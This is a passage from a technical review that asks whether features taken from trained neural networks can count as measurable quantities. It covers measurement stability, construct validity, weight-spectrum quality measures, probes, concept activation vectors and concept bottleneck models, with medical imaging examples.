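A simpler model built on extracted features will usually make somewhat different predictions from the network. Under this definition, that makes it a separate model, so scientists have to test its accuracy from scratch. The definition also covers the assumptions behind each measurement, so a hospital that used a second network to measure the area of a lung would have to include that network's weights among them.

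### When two instruments disagree

Two instruments may give different values for the same thing, even if each gives a single value with a stated precision. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) asks when people can treat a trained model's output as a measurement. She requires measurement stability, which means that equally legitimate trained versions of the model agree on the value of the quantity they are meant to measure. Legitimate versions can differ in their training data, sensors or the institution that uses them, but they must have the same target, so a model of surface temperature isn't a legitimate version of a model of air temperature.

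Her formal definition compares every pair of legitimate versions. Let $r_i(o, c)$ be the value that version $i$ gives for observation $o$ in circumstances $c$, where the circumstances may vary only in ways that leave the meaning of the quantity unchanged. Each version may first convert the observation into inputs of its own. Stability then requires

$$r_i(o, c) \approx r_j(o, c) \quad \text{for every } i, j, o \text{ and } c.$$

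Two quantities related by $\approx$ may differ by a harmless change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A robustness test varies the input to a fixed model, and a stability test varies the model while keeping the observation fixed.

A small example shows why ordinary accuracy scores can miss a disagreement. Two thermometers, A and B, measure three true temperatures:

| True value (°C) | A | B | A − B |
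|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 29 | 31 | −2 |

A and B both have a mean squared error of 2/3, and both stay within one degree of the truth. The difference between them averages zero but falls steadily from +2 to −2 degrees. This matters when studying a trend. The true temperature rises by 20 degrees from the first case to the last, but A shows a rise of 18 and B a rise of 22.

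The definition also depends on which changes of scale count as harmless. In the example, B's reading is always 11/9 of A's minus 40/9, so the two thermometers would agree perfectly if researchers could use any straight-line conversion. But unlike the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is fixed in advance, this one exists only to remove the disagreement. Using it would mean recalibrating one thermometer to match the other without knowing which is right. Researchers should therefore decide which conversions to permit, and how much disagreement to tolerate, before they compare instruments.

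### The air-quality study

Žliobaitė looked for this kind of disagreement in a public dataset of air-quality readings. She fitted two models that infer temperature from absolute humidity, relative humidity and pollutant sensors. One used sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and the other used sensors for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She trained both on the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%, so that conditions had time to change.

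The models had similar errors in both periods, and these errors grew similarly when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. Their error intervals also had similar coverage, reasonably close to the stated levels. By the usual standards, either model could replace the other, but the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature. She concludes that their outputs are useful predictions but not measurements of temperature.

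The study is only indirect evidence about deep networks, because both models are linear regressions. A linear regression normally has a single best fit, so retraining it on the same data and sensors would give the same model. All the disagreement comes from the choice of sensors. The study doesn't test whether a network trained twice on the same data would measure the same thing.

The temperature task is also unusual because physicists can calculate temperature from the two humidity readings that the models share. Dividing absolute humidity by relative humidity gives the most water vapour the air could hold, which rises with temperature along a known curve, so a textbook formula might do better than either model. A linear model can only approximate this curve, so its errors will tend to vary with temperature, and different extra sensors will change those errors differently.

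*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) proposes that researchers average over a variation if the reported result doesn't mention it and any of its settings could replace another. Otherwise, they should report each setting separately. This rule also addresses a possible objection that models with different sensors aren't versions of the same instrument. Under it, the two models should agree if their users report only "temperature", as people do with mercury and electronic thermometers.

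Li and Ni show that averaging across prompt settings can hide a reversal in which model scores higher. They compared two small language models on a set of multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. The average of the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead.

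They also provide evidence about networks, which the air-quality study lacks. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, three times on small photographs from 100 categories, with a different random starting point each time. For each unit in the layer before the output, they correlated its activations in one trained version with those of the same-numbered unit in another. The average correlation was 0.003, so we can infer almost nothing about a unit in one version from what the same-numbered unit does in another.

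Li and Ni then used half of the test images to find the rotation or reflection that best matched one version's activations to another's. When they applied it to the other half, the average correlation rose to 0.813. Distances between pairs of images, which don't change under rotation or reflection, had a similar reliability of 0.823. The three networks had evidently learned much of the same information but spread it across their units differently. Single activations therefore fail the stability test, and distances come much closer to passing it. These results come from three versions of one fairly small network, and a correlation of about 0.8 would be poor for two thermometers. Later methods that look for features in combinations of units also have stability problems, since two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries.

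### Does the number track the concept?

Instruments can also agree because they share an error. Networks that have learned where collapsed lungs tend to occur, for example, might all yield the same number, but that number would measure position instead of collapse. Construct validity is the extent to which a number measures the intended concept.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), writing for economists in *The Measurement Revolution?*, distinguish whether a definition is adequate from whether a procedure implements it correctly. Suppose a team defines the severity of a collapsed lung as the share of the chest cavity filled by air outside the lung. Doctors might object to this definition, saying that severity also depends on how well the patient is breathing. The team can separately check whether a program calculates that share correctly from an X-ray by comparing its results with careful measurements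 by hand.

For concepts that nobody can observe directly, Dell and Rambachan recommend a method that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. Researchers use theory to predict what the quantity should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be across settings, then check these predictions against data. For instance, the severity score should rise with the volume of air seen on a CT scan but shouldn't depend on which machine took the X-ray. No single check is decisive, but each rules out some rival interpretations. A failed check may also mean that the theory was wrong, rather than the measure. Scientists settled most of these questions long ago for well-established quantities such as length and temperature, which is a good reason to prefer them as features.

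Researchers sometimes skip these checks and name a convenient number after the concept they want to measure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "measurement by renaming" in *The Proxy Presumption*. One of their examples is the novelty of a scientific paper, which researchers have measured by comparing the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent texts. They often use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose each list has just two entries, one for the idea and one for the topic. Two papers with opposite ideas on the same topic, (1, 10) and (−1, 10), have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, because the topic entry is much larger than the idea entry.

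Real representations are harder to interpret because the idea may not have its own entry. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen in networks trained without labels. Suppose texts vary independently in idea, $c$, and topic, $z$, and both follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. A network could represent each text by $c$ and $z$, or by the mixtures $(c+z)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c-z)/\sqrt{2}$. The mixtures are also independent and follow the same distribution, so both representations can fit the texts equally well, and training does not favour the one that people would find meaningful.

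Training with labels adds constraints, so the proof doesn't directly cover classifiers. But Li and Ni point out that the training of ResNet-18 depends on the activations they studied only through a linear output layer, which leaves the network nearly free to mix them. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the network before naming one of its activations. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether a measure ranks cases correctly when experts already agree on the answer, and whether it adds information beyond obvious alternatives such as topic or length.

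### A checklist for extracted features

An extracted feature should pass four tests before scientists treat it as a measurable quantity in a new model:

1. People can obtain it by a written procedure without running the network under assessment. If they derive it from other quantities, they can state the formula and measure those quantities directly. If they use another trained model, they count its assumptions as well.
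2. Each direct reading gives one central value and one convex error region, which is small enough for the intended use. Imperceptible changes to the input don't move the value outside that region. The procedure also has a stated range in which it works.
3. Equally legitimate instruments and trained versions agree within a tolerance set in advance, and their differences show no trend across the domain of applicability.
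4. The quantity correlates with what theory says it should, and doesn't merely track something else, such as the hospital or the machine.

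## Features taken from activations and weights

The easiest quantities to extract from a trained network are its weights and the activations it computes for each input. Researchers have long used activations to build more accurate classifiers and weights to judge which networks are good. They can do both without knowing what the numbers represent, so neither use guarantees features that people can measure.

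### Replacing the last layer

The oldest way to take features from activations is to train a network as usual, remove its last layer, run every example through the remaining layers and train a different classifier on the resulting activations. Huang and LeCun (2006) did this to recognise types of objects in images in *Large-Scale Learning with SVM and Convolutional for Generic Object Categorization*. Their second classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin.

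Notley and Magdon-Ismail (2018), in *Examining the Use of Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, tested this approach on five datasets with seven network designs. Three datasets contained small images: handwritten digits, drawings of graphs from nine sources, and silhouettes of objects in 101 categories. The other two, on shuttle data and epileptic seizures, were numerical. They removed the last layer of each network, which left 256 activations per example, and trained two classifiers on these activations. One was an SVM and the other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a new example the most common class among the training examples most similar to it. For comparison, they trained both classifiers on the raw data. The table gives the best accuracy of each method, in per cent.

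| Data | Network alone | SVM, raw data | SVM, activations | Neighbours, raw data | Neighbours, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.31 | 97.51 | 99.34 | 96.68 | 99.20 |
| Graphs | 75.63 | 71.17 | 75.87 | 23.79 | 74.66 |
| Silhouettes | 20.10 | 33.46 | 33.98 | 60.08 | 60.81 |
| Shuttle | 84.35 | 97.79 | 99.95 | 99.79 | 99.85 |
| Seizures | 31.65 | 18.55 | 55.65 | 33.05 | 42.25 |

Activations gave better results than raw data in all ten comparisons, and the SVM trained on activations beat the network itself on every dataset. On the digits, however, its lead over the network was only three images out of 10,000. The large gains came on datasets where the network did badly. In the shuttle data, 80% of the examples belong to one class, so a network that scores 84% is only four points better than always predicting that class. Some of the raw-data baselines also look poor. The 18.55%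 on the seizure data is below the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common classes. Notley and Magdon-Ismail also mention an earlier study in which the SVM did slightly worse than the original network.

The recipe fails the checklist's first test for measurable features, because nobody can obtain the 256 activations without running the network. It also adds assumptions, since the new classifier depends on all the weights in the remaining layers as well as its own parameters. A nearest-neighbour classifier must also store its training examples, which for the digits means 60,000 examples with 256 activations each, or about 15 million numbers. Li and Ni's results showed that single activations also fail the stability test.

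Notley and Magdon-Ismail suggest comparing network features with features that experts in each field would choose. We would learn more about Scorzato's proposal from that comparison than from the one they made, because people could measure the experts' features directly. Activations may still help people find such features, for instance by training probes to predict a named property from them.

### What stays the same between training runs

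Two networks trained on the same task can have entirely different weights and still be about equally accurate. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) look for something such networks share by treating a network's trained weights as random draws from a distribution that training has shaped. Scorzato cites this work on "rainbow" networks.

The model starts with a single layer of $d$ units. Each unit $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$, drawn independently from a distribution $\pi$. Its activation for an input $x$ is $\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle)$, where $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU. To compare two images $x$ and $x'$, we can multiply their activations unit by unit and take the average:

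$$\hat{k}(x,x') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x'\rangle) \;\longrightarrow\; k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\bigl[\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w,x'\rangle)\bigr].$$

Mathematicians call this average a kernel. It measures how similar two images are after passing through the layer. As the number of units grows, the average converges to a fixed value, for the same reason that the average of many dice rolls does. Two wide layers with different weights therefore have nearly the same kernel if both sets of weights come from the same $\pi$.

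If two layers have the same kernel value for every pair of images, their activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Suppose one network gives two images the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another gives them (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The individual numbers don't match, but in both networks the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Shared kernel values would explain why the activations of Li and Ni's networks matched so much better after a rotation.

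The next layer has to compensate for that rotation. In the first network, a unit with weights (2, 1) computes totals of 2 and 1 for the two images. To get the same totals, the second network needs a unit with weights (0.4, 2.2), which is (2, 1) turned by the same angle. Guth and colleagues assume that all dependence between layers takes this form. If $\phi_{j-1}(x)$ stands for the activations of the previous layer in the limit of infinite width, the kernel of layer $j$ is

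$$k_j(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi_j}\bigl[\sigma(\langle w,\phi_{j-1}(x)\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w,\phi_{j-1}(x')\rangle)\bigr].$$

The distributions $\pi_j$, together with the last layer, then fix what a very wide network computes, whatever its individual weights happen to be.

In the simplest version, each $\pi_j$ is a normal distribution with mean zero. Its covariance $C_j$ then describes it completely. This is a table showing how strongly each pair of incoming weights varies together across the units of the layer. Anyone who has the table can generate a new layer,

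$$W_j = G_j\,\hat{C}_j^{1/2},$$

where $G_j$ contains independent random numbers and $\hat{C}_j$ is the covariance after rotation to match the layer below. In trained networks, most of the covariance also lies along a few directions. In one network that was 128 units wide, Guth and colleagues could discard all but about 30 directions in a layer without harming accuracy.

### Rebuilding a network from its covariances

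The strongest evidence for this picture comes from CIFAR-10. Guth and colleagues used scattering networks, whose spatial filters are fixed wave patterns of different orientations and scales, so training sets only the weights that combine the filters' outputs. They trained a network with seven hidden layers and kept only an estimate of the covariance of each layer's weights. Then they drew new random weights layer by layer, rotating each layer to fit the one before.

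At the largest width, the trained network classified 92% of the test images correctly and the rebuilt one 85%. Retraining only the rebuilt network's last layer raised its accuracy to 89%. Besides the covariances, rebuilding required the trained network's activations on the training images to find the rotations, and the 85% version also reused the trained network's last layer.

Most kernel methods without learned features score below 83% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the covariances hold much of what the network learned. But Guth and colleagues also cite an untrained kernel that reached 90%. A cleaner test would be to rebuild the same scattering network with untrained covariances and measure how far its accuracy falls.

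The approximation gets worse in narrower networks, and on ImageNet it is inadequate at the widths people use in practice. It also relies on the fixed filters, because a single normal distribution can't reproduce the spatial filters that ordinary image networks learn. The weaker claim, that activations agree up to a rotation, holds more widely, but in the last few layers of an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, the mismatch after rotation was still about as large as the activations.

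### Does every weight count as an assumption?

Scorzato counts a network's weights among its assumptions unless researchers find simple conditions under which such details don't matter. Rainbow networks are a partial exception. In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, training mainly stretched the weights along a few directions and left the random starting pattern largely intact. Much of the detail in the trained weights therefore reflects only their random starting values.

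The saving is modest. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 units has 16,384 weights, while a covariance restricted to 30 directions takes about 3,400 numbers. At four digits each, those numbers take about 13,600 characters for one layer, already more than the 10,000 that Scorzato allows for a typical scientific model with its background theories. Guth and colleagues found that the training images alone, without their labels, predict many of the important directions, especially in early layers. Using the images this way could shorten the description further, but they would then be part of the assumptions.

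The guarantee behind the shorter description is also weak at realistic widths. Guth and colleagues prove that the squared error of a single random layer shrinks at least as fast as $d^{-\eta}$, with

$$\eta = \frac{\alpha-1}{2(2\alpha-1)},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly the variance of the activations falls from one direction to the next. If $\alpha = 2$, halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as many units. If $\alpha = 1.1$, it takes about 17 million times as many, and the values measured in trained networks are close to 1. In practice the error falls much faster than this, but then the evidence is an observation about particular networks and not a theorem.

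Equal accuracy is not enough to make a rebuilt network the same model as the original. A rebuilt network that scores 89% instead of 92% must disagree with the original on at least 3% of the images, which makes it a different model under Scorzato's definition. It is no longer safe to count every weight as an assumption in wide networks on fairly easy tasks, but nobody has yet shown which weights can be left out of the count for the networks that hospitals would use.

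Even a very short list of covariances wouldn't supply the features that the remedy needs. A covariance describes the network and stays the same for every patient's X-ray. A doctor can measure the width of a lung on an X-ray, but nothing in the patient corresponds to the covariance of layer 4. Projecting the activations onto the important directions does give a quantity for each patient. In the first layer, this projection is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, which a short program could compute. In deeper layers, it requires all the layers below, so it has the same problem as the 256 activations.

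### Judging a network by its weights

Other researchers use the weights to estimate how good a network is. If $W$ is the weight matrix of a layer, the eigenvalues of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Before training, the weights are random and the eigenvalues stay within a calculable range. After training, some eigenvalues are far larger. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) describes this "heavy tail" with a power law, in which eigenvalues of size $u$ occur with a frequency proportional to $u^{-\alpha}$. This $\alpha$ is fitted to the weights and is unrelated to the one above. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

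Their measure multiplies each layer's $\alpha$ by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results over the layers. In nearly every family of published image networks they examined, lower values went with higher test accuracy. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) obtained good predictions from this and several related measures when they compared networks within a family. Computing these measures requires no data, which helps when a company publishes a network but keeps its training data secret.

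Mahoney is also a co-author of the most detailed re-examination. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, say that the earlier measures lacked a rigorous statistical justification, and derive a new one from the last layer alone. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathcal{F} = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}},$$

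and lower values should mean a better network. Three eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1, while 0.1, 1 and 10 give 3.7, so a wide spread counts against a network. This already suggests that a heavier tail isn't always better. Under their model of the eigenvalues there is indeed a best degree of heaviness, at least while a second parameter of the distribution stays fixed.

Across families of image networks, the new measure had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy on ImageNet, much stronger than that of the older measures. That figure excludes vision transformers, a common modern design that processes an image as a set of patches, and networks that use dropout (switching off random units during training) just before the last layer. The new measure failed for both groups, and the older measures also failed for vision transformers. The new measure was meant to make labelled data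 unnecessary, but someone with a new type of network still needs such data to check whether the measure applies.

For language models, Wilson and colleagues report correlations between the measure and accuracy of −0.66 in the Pythia series and −0.77 in Qwen3.5, each based on only six models. If the measure were unrelated to accuracy, a rank correlation at least that strong in the expected direction would still occur about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. Larger models also tend to score better, so ranking the models in each series by size might predict accuracy equally well.

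Their strongest results come from following single networks through training, where the measure's correlation with test error was between 0.93 and 0.99. However, the measure contains an adjustable constant, which they set using the weights from the point when test error was lowest. When they recalculated the constant at each stage of training for the image networks, the correlation was poor. They acknowledge that the constant has to be tuned afterwards, so for now the measure can't be used to decide when to stop training.

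The power law itself is in dispute. Guth and colleagues agree that trained weights don't look like purely random ones, but attribute most of the difference to the covariances. In one late layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, over 25% of the eigenvalues lay outside the range expected for random weights, compared with 8% after they removed the effect of the covariance. They also found that the largest eigenvalues fell off exponentially with rank, rather than as a power law. Since these were scattering networks, the result may not hold for the networks Martin and Mahoney studied.

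A more basic problem for a hospital is that none of these measures can show that a network is being used on patients unlike those it was trained on, because the weights, and any number computed from them, are fixed once training ends. The chest X-ray networks that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse at a second hospital system, though their weights had not changed. Weight measures may still help an engineer choose between two networks or find a badly trained layer.

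### Checking whether a layer supports the answer

A measure can detect a problem with a particular input only if it uses the activations. In the doctoral thesis *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing* (University of Bologna, 2026), Manovi develops indicators of this type from summaries called "peepholes". The indicators are meant for settings such as satellites, where a computer has too little power to run a network many times to see whether its answer changes.

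Building one takes several steps. Manovi first uses a layer's weights and offsets to find the directions of input to which the layer responds most strongly, and describes each training example by its position along those directions. A standard clustering method then groups the examples. When a new input arrives, the distances $d_c$ from its position to the centres of the clusters become scores that add up to 1:

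$$s_c = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}.$$

The simplest indicator records whether the nearest cluster matches the network's predicted class. A finer one accepts the prediction only if the score of the predicted class's cluster exceeds a chosen threshold.

Manovi tested these indicators on VGG8b, a small image network, using CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. Of the 1,024 directions in the layer before the output, nine were enough to keep the network's accuracy within 0.1% of the original. Both datasets have ten classes, and comparing ten class scores takes nine differences. The nine directions may therefore contain little more than the network's classification, which Scorzato has ruled out as a measurable quantity.

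In a second experiment, Manovi blended two images from different classes in gradually changing proportions. The network's confidence switched abruptly from one class to the other, while the cluster scores changed smoothly and began to fall before the network changed its answer. Manovi interprets this as an early sign of ambiguity, but part of the smoothness may come from the formula. A softmax with a high temperature also changes gradually, so the fair comparison would be with a network whose confidence had been recalibrated.

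A further method combines several layers. For each layer, Manovi records how often the training examples in each cluster belonged to each class, which turns a new input's cluster into a list of class shares. Placing these lists side by side gives a table $P(x)$ that shows how the evidence for each class develops through the network. Averaging the tables of reliable training examples gives a typical table $\bar{P}_t$ for every class $t$. The consistency score is the cosine similarity between the new table and the typical one for the predicted class:

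$$s(x) = \frac{\langle P(x), \bar{P}_t\rangle}{\lVert P(x)\rVert\,\lVert \bar{P}_t\rVert}.$$

Manovi reports that departures from the typical pattern accompany misclassifications, distribution shift and adversarial examples in both a transformer and convolutional networks. The score is therefore a plausible warning signal, and unlike the weight measures, it can differ between patients.

The indicator still measures self-consistency. Manovi says that high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the network misclassified some test images even when network and cluster fully matched. The same could happen in a hospital with the X-ray network that seemed to rely on the upper right of the chest to detect collapsed lungs. If training had grouped patients by that location, a false alarm there would fall into the "collapsed lung" cluster, and the indicator would show high agreement for a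 wrong diagnosis.

Numbers taken from inside a network can also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues extract two features from each of three layers and link them in a Bayesian network, a model made of probability tables. To imitate distribution shift, they shift one feature at a time and measure how far the probabilities move. A softmax converts the six distances into importance weights. These weights depend on the measure of distance, and no evidence from outside the network shows which result is right. With one measure, the weights range from 0.14 to 0.19, so the features look almost equally important. With another measure from the same experiment, a different feature ranks first, and the same formula would give it practically all the weight.

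## Human-named concepts inside a network

Activations are easier to interpret when they might encode something people already know how to measure. For example, radiologists grade how narrow a knee joint has become, and dermatologists record whether a mole has a bluish-white veil. Researchers can look for such concepts in a trained network, or build a network that has to base its predictions on them. Scorzato's remedy depends on whether a person with an instrument could supply the concept's value in place of the network, and on how much accuracy the prediction would then lose.

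### Probes

A probe is a small model that learns from labelled examples to read a known property from the activations $h$ of one layer, while the network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $A$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and offsets. Its input is a list of activations and its output is a probability for each possible label.

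*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language network that represents each word in a sentence by a list of numbers. A linear probe picked the right part of speech, out of 45 categories, for 97.2% of words. This accuracy could mean that ELMo encodes grammar, or only that its numbers identify each word and the probe has memorised the word's usual category. To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and trained the probe on those labels, which they call a control task. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real categories minus its accuracy on the random ones.

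The linear probe scored 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. We can therefore learn little about ELMo from this probe's slightly higher accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the activations themselves may make the random labels easy to recover, in which case the probe isn't responsible for a high control score. The choice of control also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that could score well just by detecting how far a language model is in its reasoning. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. A control probe can still use position, so any advantage of the real probe must come from something else.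 For chest X-rays, researchers could shuffle the labels within each hospital to check that a probe does more than recognise the hospital.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property, but the network may not use it. For example, a network that detects collapsed lungs might encode a patient's sex without this affecting its diagnoses. A probe also gives people no way to enter a measurement of the property, so a doctor's more accurate measurement wouldn't change the network's prediction. Probes can suggest quantities to try in a new model, but they can't show how much worse the old model would perform without its own version of those quantities.

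### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a way to test whether a concept affects the output. To study stripes in a network that recognises zebras, they collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and run both through the network. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector $v_C$. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $h_k$ for the score of class $k$ computed from them, the sensitivity to the concept is

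$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

Suppose the layer has two units. The zebra score rises by 3 when the first unit's activation increases by 1, and falls by 1 when the second unit's activation increases by 1. If the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score by the size of the step. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the sensitivity is positive.

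Even a random set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. They also trained networks on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test.

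Researchers used TCAV to examine a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases one level too high. For the mild grade, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm more typical of the next grade up. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the weight the network gave this sign. TCAV identified a plausible cause of the error, but it provides no way to make that change.

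The direction also reflects whatever else the example images share. When Kim and colleagues used a direction learned from pictures of chief executives to sort images of stripes, pinstripes ranked first. The TCAV score leaves out the size of the effect, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on a concept. If everything above the chosen layer is linear, the sensitivity is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1. A doctor can count aneurysms in a photograph of the retina, and TCAV may show that they are worth counting, but using the count would still require building a separate model.

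### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has a place to enter such a count. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}),$$

where $g$ is a network that turns an image $x$ into a short list of concept values, and $f$ is a smaller model that sees only those values. They trained it in three ways. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the concept values that people recorded. In the sequential version, it learns from the values that $g$ predicts. In the joint version, $f$ and $g$ learn together by minimising

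$$L_Y\bigl(f(g(x)), y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g(x), c\bigr),$$

where $L_Y$ is the error in the final prediction, $L_{C_j}$ is the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

The medical example uses 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people who had arthritis or were at risk of it. The task is to predict the severity of arthritis from an X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts, which radiologists assess by eye, describe narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and hardened bone in different parts of the knee. The table gives root-mean-square errors. Concept errors are in standard deviations, so always guessing a concept's average would give an error of about 1.

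| Model | Error in severity | Error in concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probes) |

Here the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and it gave better concept values than probes on the ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint bottleneck was slightly less accurate, misidentifying 19.9% of the birds compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. But when Koh and colleagues gave each species a typical background in training and changed it in testing, the bottleneck misidentified 48.2% of the birds and the ordinary network 62.7%.

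### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct the predicted value for bone spurs and use $f$ to recompute the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in severity from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate of the three, because its $f$ was trained on recorded values. In a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, however, corrections made the predictions slightly worse.

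The simulation may overstate what a radiologist could achieve. Readers had assessed bone spurs and hardened bone only in people who reached at least grade 2 on the original five-point scale, in either knee, at some point in the study. Koh and colleagues set these concepts to zero for everyone else. A recorded bone spur therefore also indicates that the person reached grade 2 at some point, which a radiologist seeing one X-ray wouldn't know. Arthritis severity is also a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to grade it. A single reader recorded the spurs and hardened bone, so the data can't show whether two radiologists would agree, as the checklist for measurable features requires.

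Even so, the independent bottleneck comes close to what Scorzato proposes. A radiologist could fill in the ten values without running $g$. The remaining model, $f$, has 3,151 adjustable numbers, or about 12,600 characters at four digits each, which is not far above Scorzato's limit of 10,000 for a typical scientific model. A linear $f$ would need only 11 numbers. Koh and colleagues found that a linear version was about as accurate before corrections but gained less from them, and they couldn't explain why.

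### Bottlenecks fitted after training

Few datasets come with expert labels for every concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this problem by adding the bottleneck to a network that someone has already trained. They find a concept activation vector $c_i$ for each concept, often using a separate set of images, and turn the activations $f(x)$ into concept values:

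$$s_i(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}.$$

A linear model with few non-zero coefficients then predicts the class from these values.

For skin lesions, the bottleneck used eight concepts that dermatologists recognise, such as bluish-white veils and irregular streaks. It distinguished malignant from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second collection of images the gap was larger, with 0.736 for the bottleneck and 0.821 for the original. A hybrid version, which adds a second predictor with access to all the activations, reached 0.962 on the first collection and 0.801 on the second. But the second predictor uses features that have no names, so a dermatologist can't supply them.

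The coefficients agreed with medical knowledge, with veils counting towards malignancy. But high accuracy is poor evidence that the values mean what their names suggest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and got similar accuracy on photographs in 100 categories. This can happen because a linear model can recombine meaningless values into useful ones. For example, if $s_1 = 2a_1 + a_2$ and $s_2 = a_1 - a_2$, the model can recover the activation $a_1$ as $(s_1 + s_2)/3$, whatever $s_1$ and $s_2$ are called. Eight values can't hold all the information in a large network, but a decision between benign and malignant needs only one number.

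Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial images of shapes, where the colour, pattern and shape determine which of 36 classes an image belongs to. When they learned the concepts from images that looked very different from these, the final classifier was still 100% accurate. But the values for concepts such as "red" and "striped" evidently did not measure those properties, because accuracy fell to 21% when they replaced the classifier with the ideal rule for getting from true concepts to classes. It fell to 4%, barely better than guessing, when another network had labelled the concepts.

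Concepts learned from the task's own images kept 100% accuracy under the ideal rule when the labels were correct. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, accuracy was still 98%, because random mistakes average out, unlike consistent ones. A hospital would therefore do better to have doctors label some of its own images, even imperfectly, than to use concepts from elsewhere.

### Leakage

A bottleneck trained on good labels can still pass on information beyond its concepts, which researchers call leakage. Suppose some knees are healthy and have no bone spur, some have a spur and mild arthritis, and others have a spur and severe arthritis. A model might give these groups spur values of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. Rounded to yes or no, every value is correct. But $f$ can use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 to tell mild arthritis from severe, which the presence of a spur doesn't reveal. If a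 radiologist replaces these values with 1 for "spur present", that information is lost.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it for each concept by

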